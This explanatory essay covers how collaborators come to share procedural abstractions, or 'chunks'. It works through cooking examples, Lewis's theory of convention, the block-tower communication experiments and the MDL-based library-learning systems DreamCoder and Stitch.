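# Inductive biases that let agents settle on shared procedural abstractions, and what they imply for artificial collaborators

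## What two collaborators must share to carry out a procedure together

A procedural abstraction is a sequence of steps that someone stores and uses as one unit. For example, a new cook may need an instruction for each ingredient, such as "melt 30 grams of butter in the small pan" and then "stir in 30 grams of flour". With more experience, the same cook needs only "make a roux" (a roux is the cooked paste of fat and flour that thickens many sauces). McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* to explain why collaborators benefit from sharing units as well as words.

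Besides shortening the instruction, a shared routine makes planning easier. A cook who expects a colleague to make the roux as a single routine can plan without considering every way the colleague might go about it. Suppose one cook has three steps to do in order (melt the butter, stir in the flour, cook the paste), the other has five to do in order, and only one of them can use the stove at a time. Their steps can interleave in 56 different orders, but only 6 if the three steps of the roux always run together. The cooks also don't have to decide who melts the butter and who stirs in the flour. The drawback is that they can no longer split the roux between them on a busy evening.

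All of this depends on both cooks knowing the unit. If the head cook says "make a roux" to someone who has never made one, the instruction fails, and the head cook has to explain what to do with the butter and flour. In many tasks nobody supplies the units in advance, so partners have to find them while they are still learning the task. *Discovering abstractions that bridge perception, action, and communication*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, addresses why people favour some abstractions over others and what machines would need to learn similar ones.

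### Primitives, chunks, libraries and conventions

A *primitive* is a basic action that a learner can use from the start, such as stirring, pouring or placing one block. *Chunk* is a shorter term for a procedural abstraction. A learner's *library* is the set of primitives and chunks it has at a given time. A trainee cook's library may contain "melt", "stir", "pour" and "whisk", and some weeks later it may also include "make a roux". Chunks are most useful when they are *compositional*, that is, when they keep their meaning inside larger procedures. For example, "make a roux" has the same meaning in béchamel, where it is followed by adding milk, and in velouté, where it is followed by adding a light stock.

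An agent can add chunks to its library without becoming able to describe anything new. In *PACE*, Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024) built two artificial agents for a construction game, an Architect that sees the target and gives instructions and a Builder that tries to reproduce it. The Architect starts with two primitives, one for a horizontal block and one for a vertical block, with positions handled separately. These are enough to describe every scene in the game. Chunks make the descriptions shorter but give the agents more terms to learn.

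The *level of abstraction* is the size of the unit in use. A cook can talk about stirring, a roux, a béchamel or a whole lasagne.

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and expects 16 has such a bias, because the rule n² − n + 2 also fits those numbers but gives 14 next. For procedures, the bias might be a preference for a few parts that are reused often. Learners need some inductive bias, because without one they would have no basis for going beyond what they had already seen.

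A *convention* is a way of speaking or acting that partners keep to because each expects the other to. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis of convention as still arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet at either restaurant and 0 if they don't.

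On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a group handles a recurring situation of this kind is a convention if these conditions hold:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers full conformity, provided that all but one already conform;
- everyone would have preferred conformity to some other, incompatible regularity if all but one had followed that one.

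The conditions must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States qualifies as a convention, but eating and sleeping do not, although everyone does both. The word "roux" easily qualifies because any other sound would have worked as well.

### Cut, level and label

Two people who carry out a procedure together need to divide the sequence of steps at the same points, work at the same level, and use the same label for each unit. These requirements are easy to confuse because a well-practised team meets all three. For example, a béchamel can be made in eight steps: (1) melt the butter, (2) stir in the flour, (3) cook the paste, (4) pour in the milk, (5) whisk, (6) simmer, (7) add salt, (8) grate in nutmeg. Four imaginary cooks make this same sauce but have different chunks.

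| Cook | Chunks | Label for the opening chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 | roux |
| Ben | 1–3, 4–8 | roux |
| Carla | 1–2, 3–6, 7–8 | roux |
| Dénes | 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 | rántás |

Ben makes one cut, after step 3, where Anna also cuts. Their cuts are compatible, but they differ in level because Ben treats everything after the roux as one chunk and Anna treats it as two. Anna and Carla work at the same level, with three chunks each, and share the label, but their cuts conflict. Dénes has the same chunks as Anna but calls the first one by the name of a Hungarian thickener that cooks make in much the same way, often with lard.

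These mismatches are probably not equally hard to repair. An unfamiliar word prompts a question, so Anna and Dénes will quickly sort out their difference. Anna can translate Ben's large unit into two of hers, because none of her units crosses a boundary of his. The mismatch with Carla is the hardest to repair. If she makes the "roux" and hands over the pan, the paste is still uncooked, and neither cook has a reason to ask about it until the sauce tastes of flour.

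Real people differ in similar ways. Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *IBES*, gave 20 students unlimited time to write step-by-step manuals from two videos. One showed someone changing the memory in a notebook computer, and the other showed someone assembling a pump system. The manuals ranged from 2 to 13 steps for the notebook and from 5 to 16 for the pump, so the students varied widely in level of detail. They varied less in where they placed the boundaries between steps. Two raters identified seven notebook steps that at least half of the students had described, including putting the cover back on and tightening its two screws. Five students merged those two steps into one, "Closing the cover", which removed a boundary but left the surrounding ones in place. Some students instead gave each screw its own step.

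Mura and colleagues also asked 22 other students to watch one of the videos and press a button at each boundary, once for large events and once for small ones. For the notebook, these viewers marked an average of 4.6 large events and 12.0 small ones, and all the clusters of large-event boundaries also appeared among the small-event boundaries. The manuals averaged 6.6 steps, between the two. The comparison relies largely on inspecting plots of responses in one-second intervals, so it is better evidence that the boundaries roughly align than that they match exactly.

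Research on films points the same way. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* found that coarse and fine boundaries line up in time even when two different groups of viewers mark them, and that an independent group rated boundaries as stronger when more viewers had agreed on them. The number of boundaries varies more from person to person. In *Individual differences in experiential diversity shape event segmentation granularity*, Hodgetts, Berry and colleagues (2025) showed 157 young adults an eight-minute version of a Hitchcock television drama. People whose recent social and daily lives had been more varied marked more boundaries, with a correlation of 0.27. That accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation between people. The online set-up also did not record exactly when people pressed the button, so the result covers how many boundaries they marked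 but not where they placed them. Marking boundaries in a film also differs from storing a routine and using it at work.

The names people give to the parts of a procedure seem to vary more freely than the way they divide it into parts. When pairs of people rebuilt block towers from typed instructions, McCarthy and colleagues found that the instructions increasingly referred to whole towers, while different pairs' vocabularies diverged.

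Lewis's requirement that a convention have a workable alternative may help to explain why. Almost any word could serve for a roux, but screws, covers and pans give most people a reason to pause in the same places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and by Cailin O'Connor, that treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending on factors such as how likely a solution was to emerge. On this view, the label "roux" is highly conventional. Dividing the recipe after the paste is cooked is less so, though a kitchen could manage with Carla's way of dividing it if everyone adopted it.

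### Why watching a procedure does not settle the cuts

The eight steps of the béchamel have seven gaps between them, and a learner can cut or not cut at each one. This gives 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide the sequence into consecutive chunks, from one chunk of eight steps to eight chunks of one step each. All 128 reproduce the sequence exactly, so a learner who only wants to repeat what she saw has no reason to prefer one over another.

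Agreeing on a level narrows the choice of division but usually doesn't settle it. Dividing eight steps into *k* chunks means placing *k* − 1 cuts in the seven gaps between them, so the number of possible divisions for one to eight chunks is 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1. Two cooks who agree on four chunks but otherwise choose at random will pick the same division on average once in 35 tries. The total number of divisions doubles with every added step, so a procedure of 20 steps has 524,288, not counting those that nest chunks inside other chunks.

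More showings of the same procedure do not help a learner choose among the 128 divisions, because each division fits the hundredth showing as well as the first. A different procedure can help, but only for some learners. Suppose the cook then learns velouté, which starts with the same three steps but then uses stock instead of milk. A learner who prefers to store each recurring part once will cut after step 3 and use the roux in both sauces. A learner who prefers to store each recipe whole will keep two long chunks and will also make both sauces correctly. Both learners have the same evidence, including the overlap between the recipes, but the overlap gives only the learner who favours reuse a reason to cut.

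The difference matters when the cooks learn new recipes. Roux is an ingredient in three of the five French "mother sauces", so the cook who stored it separately already knows part of the next roux-based sauce she learns. She can also follow the instruction "make a roux, then wait", which a cook who stored the whole sauce as a single unit would not understand.

### Three sources of agreement

People agree on cuts far more often than they would by choosing at random among the 128 divisions. There are three possible explanations. They may have similar biases, so that two learners who see the same steps prefer the same kind of chunk. They may have similar experience, as when both cooks trained in kitchens that treated the roux as a unit. Or they may communicate, with one partner adopting the other's units or the two working them out together.

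Bias and experience are not sharply distinct. *Event Perception Differs Across Cultures* compared Indian and US viewers of everyday activities filmed in both countries, and found that the US viewers divided the activities at a higher rate. The study considers two ways culture could have an effect: people may be more familiar with some activities than others, or they may have learned to attend to different aspects of what they see. A learned habit of attention acts as a bias when a person meets a new task. "Bias" here therefore covers whatever a learner brings to the data, inborn or learned.

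Partners can also develop shared abstractions through experience with each other. In *Abstraction Facilitates Coordination in Repeated Social Interactions*, participants had to coordinate on patterned sequences of clicks on a grid whose layout gradually changed. They formed shared abstractions after a few interactions, and which ones they formed depended in predictable ways on their earlier successes. This suggests that common preferences alone did not determine the result. Biases still matter, however, because the participants must have generalised from their early successes in similar ways.

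Agreement alone cannot show which source produced it. Two cooks might both treat steps 1 to 3 as a unit because they compress recipes in the same way, because they went to the same cookery school, or because one explained the roux to the other the day before. The manuals that Mura and colleagues collected are ambiguous in the same way. The students produced them separately, so communication during the task is an unlikely explanation. But the 20 students all came from one German university, were about 25 years old on average, and had watched the same videos. They may have agreed because they perceive events in similar ways or because they had similar past experience with screws and covers.

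Anthropologists ran into a version of this problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies. Francis Galton pointed out that some of the societies might have borrowed a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor. Twenty societies with the same custom might then provide far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence.

Computer models can simply assume that collaborators divide a procedure in the same way. McCarthy and colleagues' model infers a library from the towers seen so far and gives it to both the Architect and the Builder, which assumes that they learn chunks at the same rate. The model can then explain when an Architect will risk a new expression, but the two agree on how to divide the towers from the start. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and expect real collaborators to discover useful abstractions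 at different times. In Thomas and colleagues' system, only the Architect has an explicit library. The Builder has to learn what each new message means through repeated rounds of building, so any agreement has to come through communication.

To separate the three sources, an experimenter must vary one while holding the other two constant. With people, the experimenter can fairly easily control what they see during a task and whether they may talk, but can't assign them different biases. A programmer can set the biases of artificial learners, then check whether two of them, given the same data and no contact, arrive at the same chunks.

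## What pairs of people settle on when they build block towers

McCarthy and colleagues gave pairs of strangers a building task in which a few structures recurred. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed 49 pairs. The Architect saw a scene made of blocks and sent typed instructions to the Builder, who had to reproduce it on an empty grid and could not send messages back.

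Every scene contained two towers side by side. There were three different towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, two upright and two flat. The three possible pairings each appeared once in each of four rounds, making twelve scenes, so each tower appeared eight times, four on the left and four on the right.

On each turn, the Architect sent one message of up to 100 characters. The Builder then placed some blocks and handed the turn back. Every block needed support from below and could not be moved once it was placed. The Architect could watch the Builder place the blocks, but the Builder could not ask what a message meant. After the eighth block, both partners saw how far the result differed from the target. A bonus of up to $3 rewarded good performance, and a 30-second countdown on each turn encouraged speed, but there was no penalty for exceeding it.

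McCarthy's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Consequences of Physical Assembly*, reports that the team recruited 73 pairs and excluded 24 of them, using rules it had set in advance. A pair had to reach 75 percent accuracy on at least three quarters of the scenes, and both partners had to be fluent in English and clear about the instructions. The results therefore describe pairs who managed the task reasonably well from early on. The accuracy rule probably removed any pairs who never came to understand each other's terms.

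### From blocks to towers

The accuracy score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the target shape that the Builder covered, and precision is the share of the Builder's structure that lies inside the target. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for no overlap. A Builder who places seven blocks correctly and the eighth entirely outside the target has a precision and a recall of 7/8, and so an F1 of 0.875, which is almost exactly the average in the first round.

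| Average per scene | Number in the scene | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | – | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| References to single blocks | 8 blocks | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| References to whole towers | 2 towers | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Accuracy rose while the instructions got shorter, by about 11 words per scene each round. Words such as "block" and "horizontal" became rarer, while words like "C", "L" and "shape" became more common. One Architect began by describing a tower block by block, ending with "to form a long looking C". In the last round, the Architect needed only "long C" and a position.

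To measure the change in level, four raters who did not know the hypotheses counted references to blocks and to towers. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). In round 1, Architects on average referred to nearly all eight blocks and also used a few tower names. In round 4, they averaged 1.1 tower references and 3.6 block references, which is close to the one and four that result from naming one tower and describing the other block by block. The tower names seem to have started as additions to the block-by-block description and later replaced it. Other mixtures could produce the same averages, but scenes that mixed the two kinds of reference also became less common.

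The pairs moved towards the tower level, but many had not fully reached it after twelve scenes. The measure also allowed only two answers. McCarthy explains that the raters did not look for names for smaller parts or whole scenes because the team had read the messages and found none. The team may well be right, but independent raters did not check this.

The figures in the table come from a later analysis in McCarthy's thesis. The same analysis appears as the "online unimodal study" in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses new raters and revised statistical models but covers the same 49 pairs as the 2021 paper, so its agreement with the earlier results doesn't count as a replication.

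### Different words for the same towers

While the pairs converged on the tower as a unit, their vocabularies moved further apart. McCarthy and colleagues counted how often each pair used each word in a given round, then compared the pairs with one another using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of word frequencies, *p* and *q*, it is

JSD(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½H(*p*) − ½H(*q*),

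where H(*p*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a word drawn at random from the list. With logarithms to base 2, as *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains, the divergence is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, add a helpful interpretation: the divergence is the average amount of information that one randomly chosen word gives about which of the two texts it came from.

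Suppose one pair uses only the words "C" and "L", equally often, and another uses only "C" and "J", also equally often. In the pooled text, "C" makes up half of the words and "L" and "J" a quarter each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Each pair's own text has an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting half of each pair's entropy from the pooled entropy gives a divergence of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. A reader could identify the pair from any "L" or "J", which make up half of the words in each text, but not from "C", which both pairs use equally often.

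Between the first and last rounds, the average divergence between pairs rose by 0.080 (95 percent confidence interval 0.041 to 0.118). On the base-2 scale, it would rise by the same amount if every pair replaced another 8 percent of its words with words that nobody else used. The change is modest, and part of it may come from how the measure behaves with short texts. Gerlach and colleagues show that small samples make the estimates too high, because even two samples from the same source never match exactly. If two pairs drew their words at random from the same 30 equally common words, the expected divergence would be about 0.05 for texts of 200 words and about 0.10 for texts of 100. The Architects wrote much less in the last round than in the first, which would increase this bias. Their range of words probably narrowed too, which would reduce it, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.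 Comparing samples of equal length from each round would remove most of it.

Another, less troubling reason for the rise is that the mix of words changed. In the first round every Architect needed words such as "horizontal", "vertical", "one" and "two". As those words dropped out, names for towers made up more of what remained, so the divergence could grow even if no pair ever changed its name for anything. This still fits the idea that names vary more between pairs than block descriptions do, but it doesn't require pairs to have started with similar names and then moved apart.

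The pairs' vocabularies diverged on average, but many pairs who had never met still settled on the same letter to name a shape. When McCarthy mapped the expressions from the last round, many pairs clustered around names such as "L" and "U", while some had kept to "red" and "blue" blocks throughout. Some Architects referred back to earlier scenes with phrases like "the same C again", and another hedged with "like a big C or a tower with the right side cut out".

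### The task with physical bricks, speech and gesture

In their second study, Maeda and colleagues brought 20 new pairs into a laboratory. The Architect (whom they call the Instructor) and the Builder sat in separate rooms and wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay virtual objects on the wearer's view. The Architect saw a virtual tower and recorded a message of up to two minutes in speech and gesture. The Builder played it back, saw the Architect's hands as virtual hands over the table, and built the tower from LEGO. A camera then sent the Architect a photograph of the result. As in the online study, the Builder could show progress but not talk to the Architect.

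The experiment again used three structures and four rounds, but each trial had only one tower of three blocks. Two of the towers looked like the letters C and L. The third, which the researchers labeled TREE, extended in all three dimensions and had no obvious name. Each tower had a new position and orientation every time it appeared, so an Architect who had found a name for the shape still had to explain where it stood and which way it faced.

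The success rate rose from 74 percent in the first round to 98 percent in the last. Maeda and colleagues calculated it as the share of valid messages after which the Builder's tower was correct, so it is not directly comparable with the F1 score. Architects used about 25 fewer words per trial with each round, and the share of instruction time they spent on whole towers rose from 12 to 27 percent. That share is a little less reliable than the blind raters' counts in the online study, because two of the researchers classified the references as block-level or tower-level themselves.

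Architects also changed the order of their instructions. In the first round they typically described the blocks and introduced a word for the whole tower only near the end of the message, but in later rounds the tower word came early. The first description worked as a definition, much as the "long looking C" did in the online study, because the Builder heard which blocks went where before hearing the name. The Architect could then open with the name and spend the rest of the message on position and orientation. More than half of the tower instructions in round 1 left out position, but by round 4 Architects often gave it twice, in words and with their hands.

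The evidence so far concerns how Architects talk. A Builder who hears "long C" and produces the right tower has understood the phrase, but may still be thinking of four separate blocks. The LEGO study offers a partial check because Builders could choose how to assemble the pieces. In the first round, 19 of the 20 placed the blocks on the grid one at a time. In the last round, 11 assembled the whole tower before setting it down, so they were apparently treating it as a unit of action and not only as a word. The other nine may have done so too, even if they placed the blocks one at a time, since either method gives a correct result.

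Pairs also differed in how much they relied on speech and gesture. To show where a single block should go, eight of the Architects increasingly used short, vague phrases such as "this way" combined with a gesture. Four others relied more on words and eventually stopped gesturing. Either habit can work within a pair, but a Builder used to following gestures would get less information from an Architect who had stopped using them.

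Agreement on the unit itself looks weakest for TREE. Architects called it a "T" 36 times, a "cross" 21 times and a "tree" only four times, and Maeda and colleagues cite "cross" and "T" as evidence that people chunked the tower differently. Its three blocks lay along three different axes. A "T" plausibly describes the upright block with one bar across it, whereas a "cross" describes the two bars laid over each other. If so, each word groups two of the three blocks and leaves out a different one, and the two groupings conflict in the same way as Anna's and Carla's versions of the roux. Architects mostly called C by its letter, although a few preferred "alligator" or "crocodile". Those names probably differ from "C" only as labels.

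### What the towers themselves contributed

McCarthy suggests that chunking habits may form "implicitly shared inductive biases", so each partner can reasonably assume the other divides the task in a similar way. The strongest support in the online study is that 49 pairs moved in the same direction without any contact between pairs. Conversation within a pair explains how a Builder learns the Architect's terms, but not why dozens of separate Architects began to talk about towers.

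Shared experience could still explain what the pairs settled on, because everyone saw the same towers on the same schedule. Each tower appeared in eight of the twelve scenes, but each pairing of towers appeared in only four. A learner who had no preference about size and just noticed what repeated most often would therefore have had more reason to name towers than scenes. The two towers in a scene also stood side by side as separate structures, so people could see where to divide the scene before anything repeated.

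The tower level had a further advantage because the towers looked like familiar letters. Someone describing a C-shaped tower doesn't have to invent a name or teach the shape, because their partner already knows both. Nothing equally convenient was available for most half-towers or for two towers together. The LEGO study shows how much this can matter. Instructions for L were about 23 words shorter than those for C, and instructions for TREE were about 26 words longer. TREE was also fully three-dimensional, so its longer instructions can't be attributed entirely to its missing name.

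Recurrence does not fully explain which shapes people named, however. The L and C towers had the same two blocks in their lower left corner. Each tower appeared eight times, so that corner appeared sixteen times, twice as often as any complete tower. McCarthy and colleagues' library-learning model, run on the same scenes, always learned such parts before whole towers, but people hardly ever named them. McCarthy and colleagues leave open whether the Architects did not see these parts as units or saw them and chose not to mention them. In either case, something besides frequency favoured whole towers. It could have been a bias towards larger or more complete shapes, but the gap between the towers, and the familiar letters they formed, would have had the same effect.

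Both partners also had nearly identical histories. The Architect saw each target, the Builder saw the emerging copy, and both received feedback on the same scene. McCarthy points out that in such a task an Architect can assume that the Builder has the same concepts and lose nothing by it. An expert teaching a novice can't safely make that assumption. The experiment therefore shows that pairs can find words for units when their experience already matches, but it is much weaker evidence about pairs whose experience differs.

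The LEGO study cannot fill this gap, although its pairs were new. It used only one tower per trial because nobody in the online study had named whole scenes. With a single tower, the tower and the scene are the same thing, so pairs could not choose between those two levels.

Studies of people working alone remove the influence of conversation. In *Connecting perceptual and procedural abstractions in physical construction*, McCarthy, Mattar and colleagues (2021) asked one group to divide block towers into parts by shape alone and looked at how other people built the same towers. The first group divided the shapes in consistent ways, and the most common parts appeared especially often in the second group's building procedures. In *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026), Zhao, Sansone and colleagues let people save pieces of a geometric pattern for later use, and people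 converged on similar strategies for doing so. These results add to the evidence from the paired experiment that people share a way of dividing things into parts. But the people in each study again worked on common materials.

### Separating a bias from the task

To test whether people bring a preference for towers to the task, an experimenter has to change what the task rewards. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, where 60 people worked alone on patterns in a 10 × 10 grid. Everyone had the same basic shapes and operations and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later puzzles, but the order and structure of the puzzles differed between two groups of 30. In one group, each new pattern extended an earlier solution, so it was useful to save finished patterns. In the other, the puzzles came in sets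 of four that shared a hidden component, and no puzzle's solution was a shortcut to another in the set. It was therefore useful to find and save the component, even though it was never itself the target.

The two groups saved different helpers, which broadly followed the structure of each sequence, whereas a fixed preference for saving complete patterns would have led both groups to save them. This suggests that what people store depends heavily on the tasks they expect. The design gives weaker evidence about how much bias remains once the task is taken into account. Hernandez Cano and colleagues represented inductive bias by the helpers that a large language model generated. People's helpers were more useful across the whole sequence than the model's, which shows that people differ from that model, but they could still have a bias unlike the model's.

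To apply the same approach to block towers, an experimenter would need scenes that favour different levels. In one condition, a two-block piece could recur inside towers that are otherwise always new. In another, two towers could always appear together, so that a name for the whole scene would save the most words. The experimenter would also have to use shapes without familiar names and vary the gap between the towers. If Architects still named towers in every condition, the schedule of repetitions could not be the reason. If they instead named whatever recurred, there would be little reason to think they have a special preference for towers.

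A bias is easiest to see when the evidence favors no option over another. Suppose a tower consists of a base, a post and a bar. Half of the other towers combine the same base and post with a new top, and the other half combine the same post and bar with a new base. Storing "base and post" then saves exactly as much as storing "post and bar". If people who have never met still tend to choose the same one, frequency and savings cannot explain their agreement. Showing the parts in a different order, or turning the towers upside down, would help show whether people prefer the parts that come first, the parts at the bottom or something about the shapes.

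The measurements would have to change as well. Each person should mark the units privately before the first message, so the experimenter knows what the partners already agreed on. Raters would need to record names for parts and whole scenes as well as for blocks and towers. The Builder should also have to show where one unit ends, for example by carrying out half an instruction or continuing a tower that someone else has begun.

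Finally, some pairs should include partners who have practised on different kinds of towers. The Architect could practise on towers that share a base and post, and the Builder on towers that share a post and bar. If these pairs did as well as pairs with matching practice, communication would be mainly responsible for aligning their units. If only the mismatched pairs kept misunderstanding each other, much of the easy agreement in the original experiment probably came from the towers that both partners had already seen.

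## How a preference for short descriptions picks the chunks

Pairs may have settled on whole towers because there was a gap between the towers or because the towers looked like letters. They may also have done so because tower chunks shorten the description of the series of scenes. A learner who prefers short descriptions would have a reason to store towers even if they touched each other and looked like nothing familiar. Researchers can write this preference as a formula, then calculate which chunks it favours and when two learners who share it will still choose different ones.

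Computer scientists build the preference into systems that do *library learning*, which means adding chunks to a library because they shorten the programs that solve a set of tasks. A program here is any procedure written in the library's symbols, such as a recipe or a list of block placements. In its simplest form, library learning has five steps:

1. Solve each task with the current library and keep the solutions.
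2. Look for fragments that recur in those solutions.
3. Score each fragment by the number of symbols it would save.
4. Add the best fragment to the library as a new symbol.
5. Rewrite the solutions with the new symbol, then return to step 2 until no fragment saves enough to be worth adding.

Béchamel and velouté both start with the three steps of a roux, so replacing those steps with one symbol saves two symbols in each recipe. The rewriting in step 5 lets new chunks contain earlier ones. Once "roux" is a symbol, "roux, then milk" is a fragment of only two symbols, and a cook who makes many milk-based sauces might store that next.

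### The price of a new chunk

A learner that cared only about short programs would store every solution whole, so it also needs a reason to keep its library small. In the model that McCarthy and colleagues built, the simulated partners start with 13 primitives: place a horizontal block, place a vertical block, move the hand left, move it right, and the digits 1 to 9. After each scene, the model considers adding a set of fragments *f* to the library *L* and gives each option a posterior probability, which is its probability in light of the scenes so far:

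P(*L* ∪ {*f*} | *T*₁, …, *T*_N) ∝ exp(−*w* · size(*L* ∪ {*f*})) × ∏ exp(−MDL(*T*ₙ | *L* ∪ {*f*}))

The first factor, the prior, favours small libraries, where size is the number of entries and *w* sets how strongly the learner resists adding more. The second factor, the likelihood, favours libraries that describe the scenes *T*₁ to *T*_N briefly. The *minimum description length* (MDL) of a scene is the length of the shortest program for it.

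Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

cost = *w* × (entries in the library) + (total length of the shortest programs)

The most probable library is the one that gives the shortest total description, where each library entry counts as *w* symbols. Each symbol of difference in total length changes the relative probability of two libraries by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. As McCarthy and colleagues point out, a learner with *w* = 0 would do best to store every scene, and one with an extremely high *w* would never learn a chunk.

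### A worked count

A simplified version of the building task shows how these two pressures balance. Suppose there are three towers of four blocks each. Every scene has two different towers side by side, and their order matters, so there are six possible scenes. Each appears twice. To keep the arithmetic simple, each block or chunk counts as one symbol, and the total excludes hand movements and the length of each chunk's definition. It also excludes the starting primitives, because they are the same in every library.

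Without chunks, each of the twelve scenes takes eight symbols, for a total of 96. With a chunk for each tower, a scene takes two symbols, so the programs take 24 symbols and the three new entries add 3*w*. With a chunk for each scene, the programs take 12 symbols, but the six new entries add 6*w*.

| Library | Total cost | *w* = 3 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chunks | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
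| Three tower chunks | 24 + 3*w* | 33 | 39 | 114 |
| Six scene chunks | 12 + 6*w* | 30 | 42 | 192 |

Tower chunks give a lower total than scene chunks when 24 + 3*w* < 12 + 6*w*, or *w* > 4. They give a lower total than no chunks when 24 + 3*w* < 96, or *w* < 24. Two learners could therefore differ almost sixfold in how heavily they penalize new entries and still choose the same three chunks. Towers do well because they are both fairly long and fairly common. A tower chunk saves three symbols in each of eight uses, or 24 in total, while a scene chunk saves seven in each of two uses, or 14.

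The best level also depends on how much a learner has seen. With *w* = 5, storing the first scene whole gives a total of 1 + 5 = 6, compared with 8 for no chunks and 12 for two tower chunks. The whole scene gives the lowest total because no tower has appeared twice yet, and the rule adds the same amount for a long chunk as for a short one. After all twelve scenes, tower chunks give the lowest total. If each scene then appears a third time, scene chunks do again, with 48 compared with 51 for tower chunks. An Architect and a Builder with the same preference could therefore favour different levels because one of them has had more practice.

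### What the published simulation learned

McCarthy and colleagues ran the full model on the sequences of scenes that their 49 pairs had seen, with *w* set to 1.5, 3.2 and 9.6, and sorted the model's chunks by hand into parts of towers, whole towers and whole scenes. Tower chunks emerged across a wide range of *w*, although the highest setting delayed them considerably. The pattern of repetition in the scenes was therefore enough to produce chunks at the level people chose, even though the model had no information about letters.

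The model's intermediate steps were less like people's, because it first learned parts that people rarely named, such as the corner shared by the L and C towers. Lower values of *w* produced many more of these parts.

The simplified count does not reproduce this order. The shared corner would appear 16 times but save only one symbol each time, while a tower chunk would save 24 symbols in total, so a learner adding one chunk at a time would start with a tower. The values of *w* also have different effects, because 1.5 and 3.2 would both favour scene chunks in the count. The full model includes hand movements and proposes new fragments after every scene, and either of these could explain the difference. The count illustrates the trade-off between short programs and a small library, but we can't use it to predict which chunks a particular system will learn first.

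### DreamCoder and Stitch

McCarthy and colleagues adapted their approach from DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues describe in *DreamCoder* (2021). DreamCoder works in cycles of three phases, named after waking and sleep:

- **Waking:** the system searches for programs that solve its tasks and keeps up to five for each task.
- **Abstraction:** it adds the chunks that best shorten those programs.
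- **Dreaming:** it trains a neural network to predict which library entries a task is likely to need. The network practises on tasks the system has already solved and on random programs built from the library.

The abstraction phase looks for the library *L* that maximises

P[*L*] × ∏ max P[*x* | *ρ*] P[*ρ* | *L*],

where *x* is a task, *ρ* is a program for it, and the maximum runs over different ways of writing that program. P[*x* | *ρ*] is usually 1 if the program solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The other two terms play the same roles as in McCarthy and colleagues' formula: P[*L*] favours small libraries, and P[*ρ* | *L*] favours short programs.

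Chunks help DreamCoder mainly by making solutions easier to find. Its program for sorting a list of numbers uses five function calls with the learned library, but would need 32 with only the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

Each new chunk also has a drawback, because it adds an option at every step of the search. Ellis and colleagues explain that the difficulty of the search is roughly the number of likely options raised to the power of the program's length. In the simplified building task, two kinds of block and eight placements give 2⁸ = 256 possible programs. Adding three tower chunks raises the number of options to five but shortens a scene's program to two symbols, which gives 5² = 25 programs of that length. A library of 100 entries would give 10,000. A penalty on new entries therefore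 limits the search as well as saving memory.

DreamCoder's main advance over earlier library learners was *refactoring*, or rewriting a program without changing what it does. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. In DreamCoder's starting language, the two have little useful text in common. But DreamCoder can rewrite each as "go through the list and do *f* to every number", with a different *f*, and store the shared part as a chunk with a gap for *f*. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to refactor each of these small programs, and DreamCoder represents them all in a compact data structure instead of listing them.

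Gaps make chunks much more flexible. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder 107 block towers to copy, half for training and half for testing. It learned routines for arches, pyramids, walls and bridges. The height of each was adjustable, as was the width of walls and bridges. DreamCoder then solved nearly all the test towers, while versions without chunk learning or without the neural network never solved more than 60 percent. A Builder with such a library could understand "a bridge, but taller", which someone who had memorised only one bridge could not.

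Considering so many refactorings takes a lot of time and memory. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster system called Stitch, which builds candidate chunks directly. It starts with a single gap and fills it in piece by piece. In one example, three programs contain the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*) and 3 + *x* × (2 + 1). Stitch tries partial chunks such as "3 + something" before arriving at 3 + *α* × *β*, where *α* and *β* are gaps that each program fills differently.

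Stitch is fast because it can rule out many candidates without completing them. Filling in a gap makes a chunk more specific, so it can match only places it already matched. No completed version can therefore save more than the total length of the text in those places. In the simplified building task, suppose Stitch has already found a tower chunk that saves 20 symbols after counting the symbols in its own definition. A partial chunk that matches only the two showings of one scene covers 16 symbols in total. Completing it could save at most 16, so Stitch can drop it.

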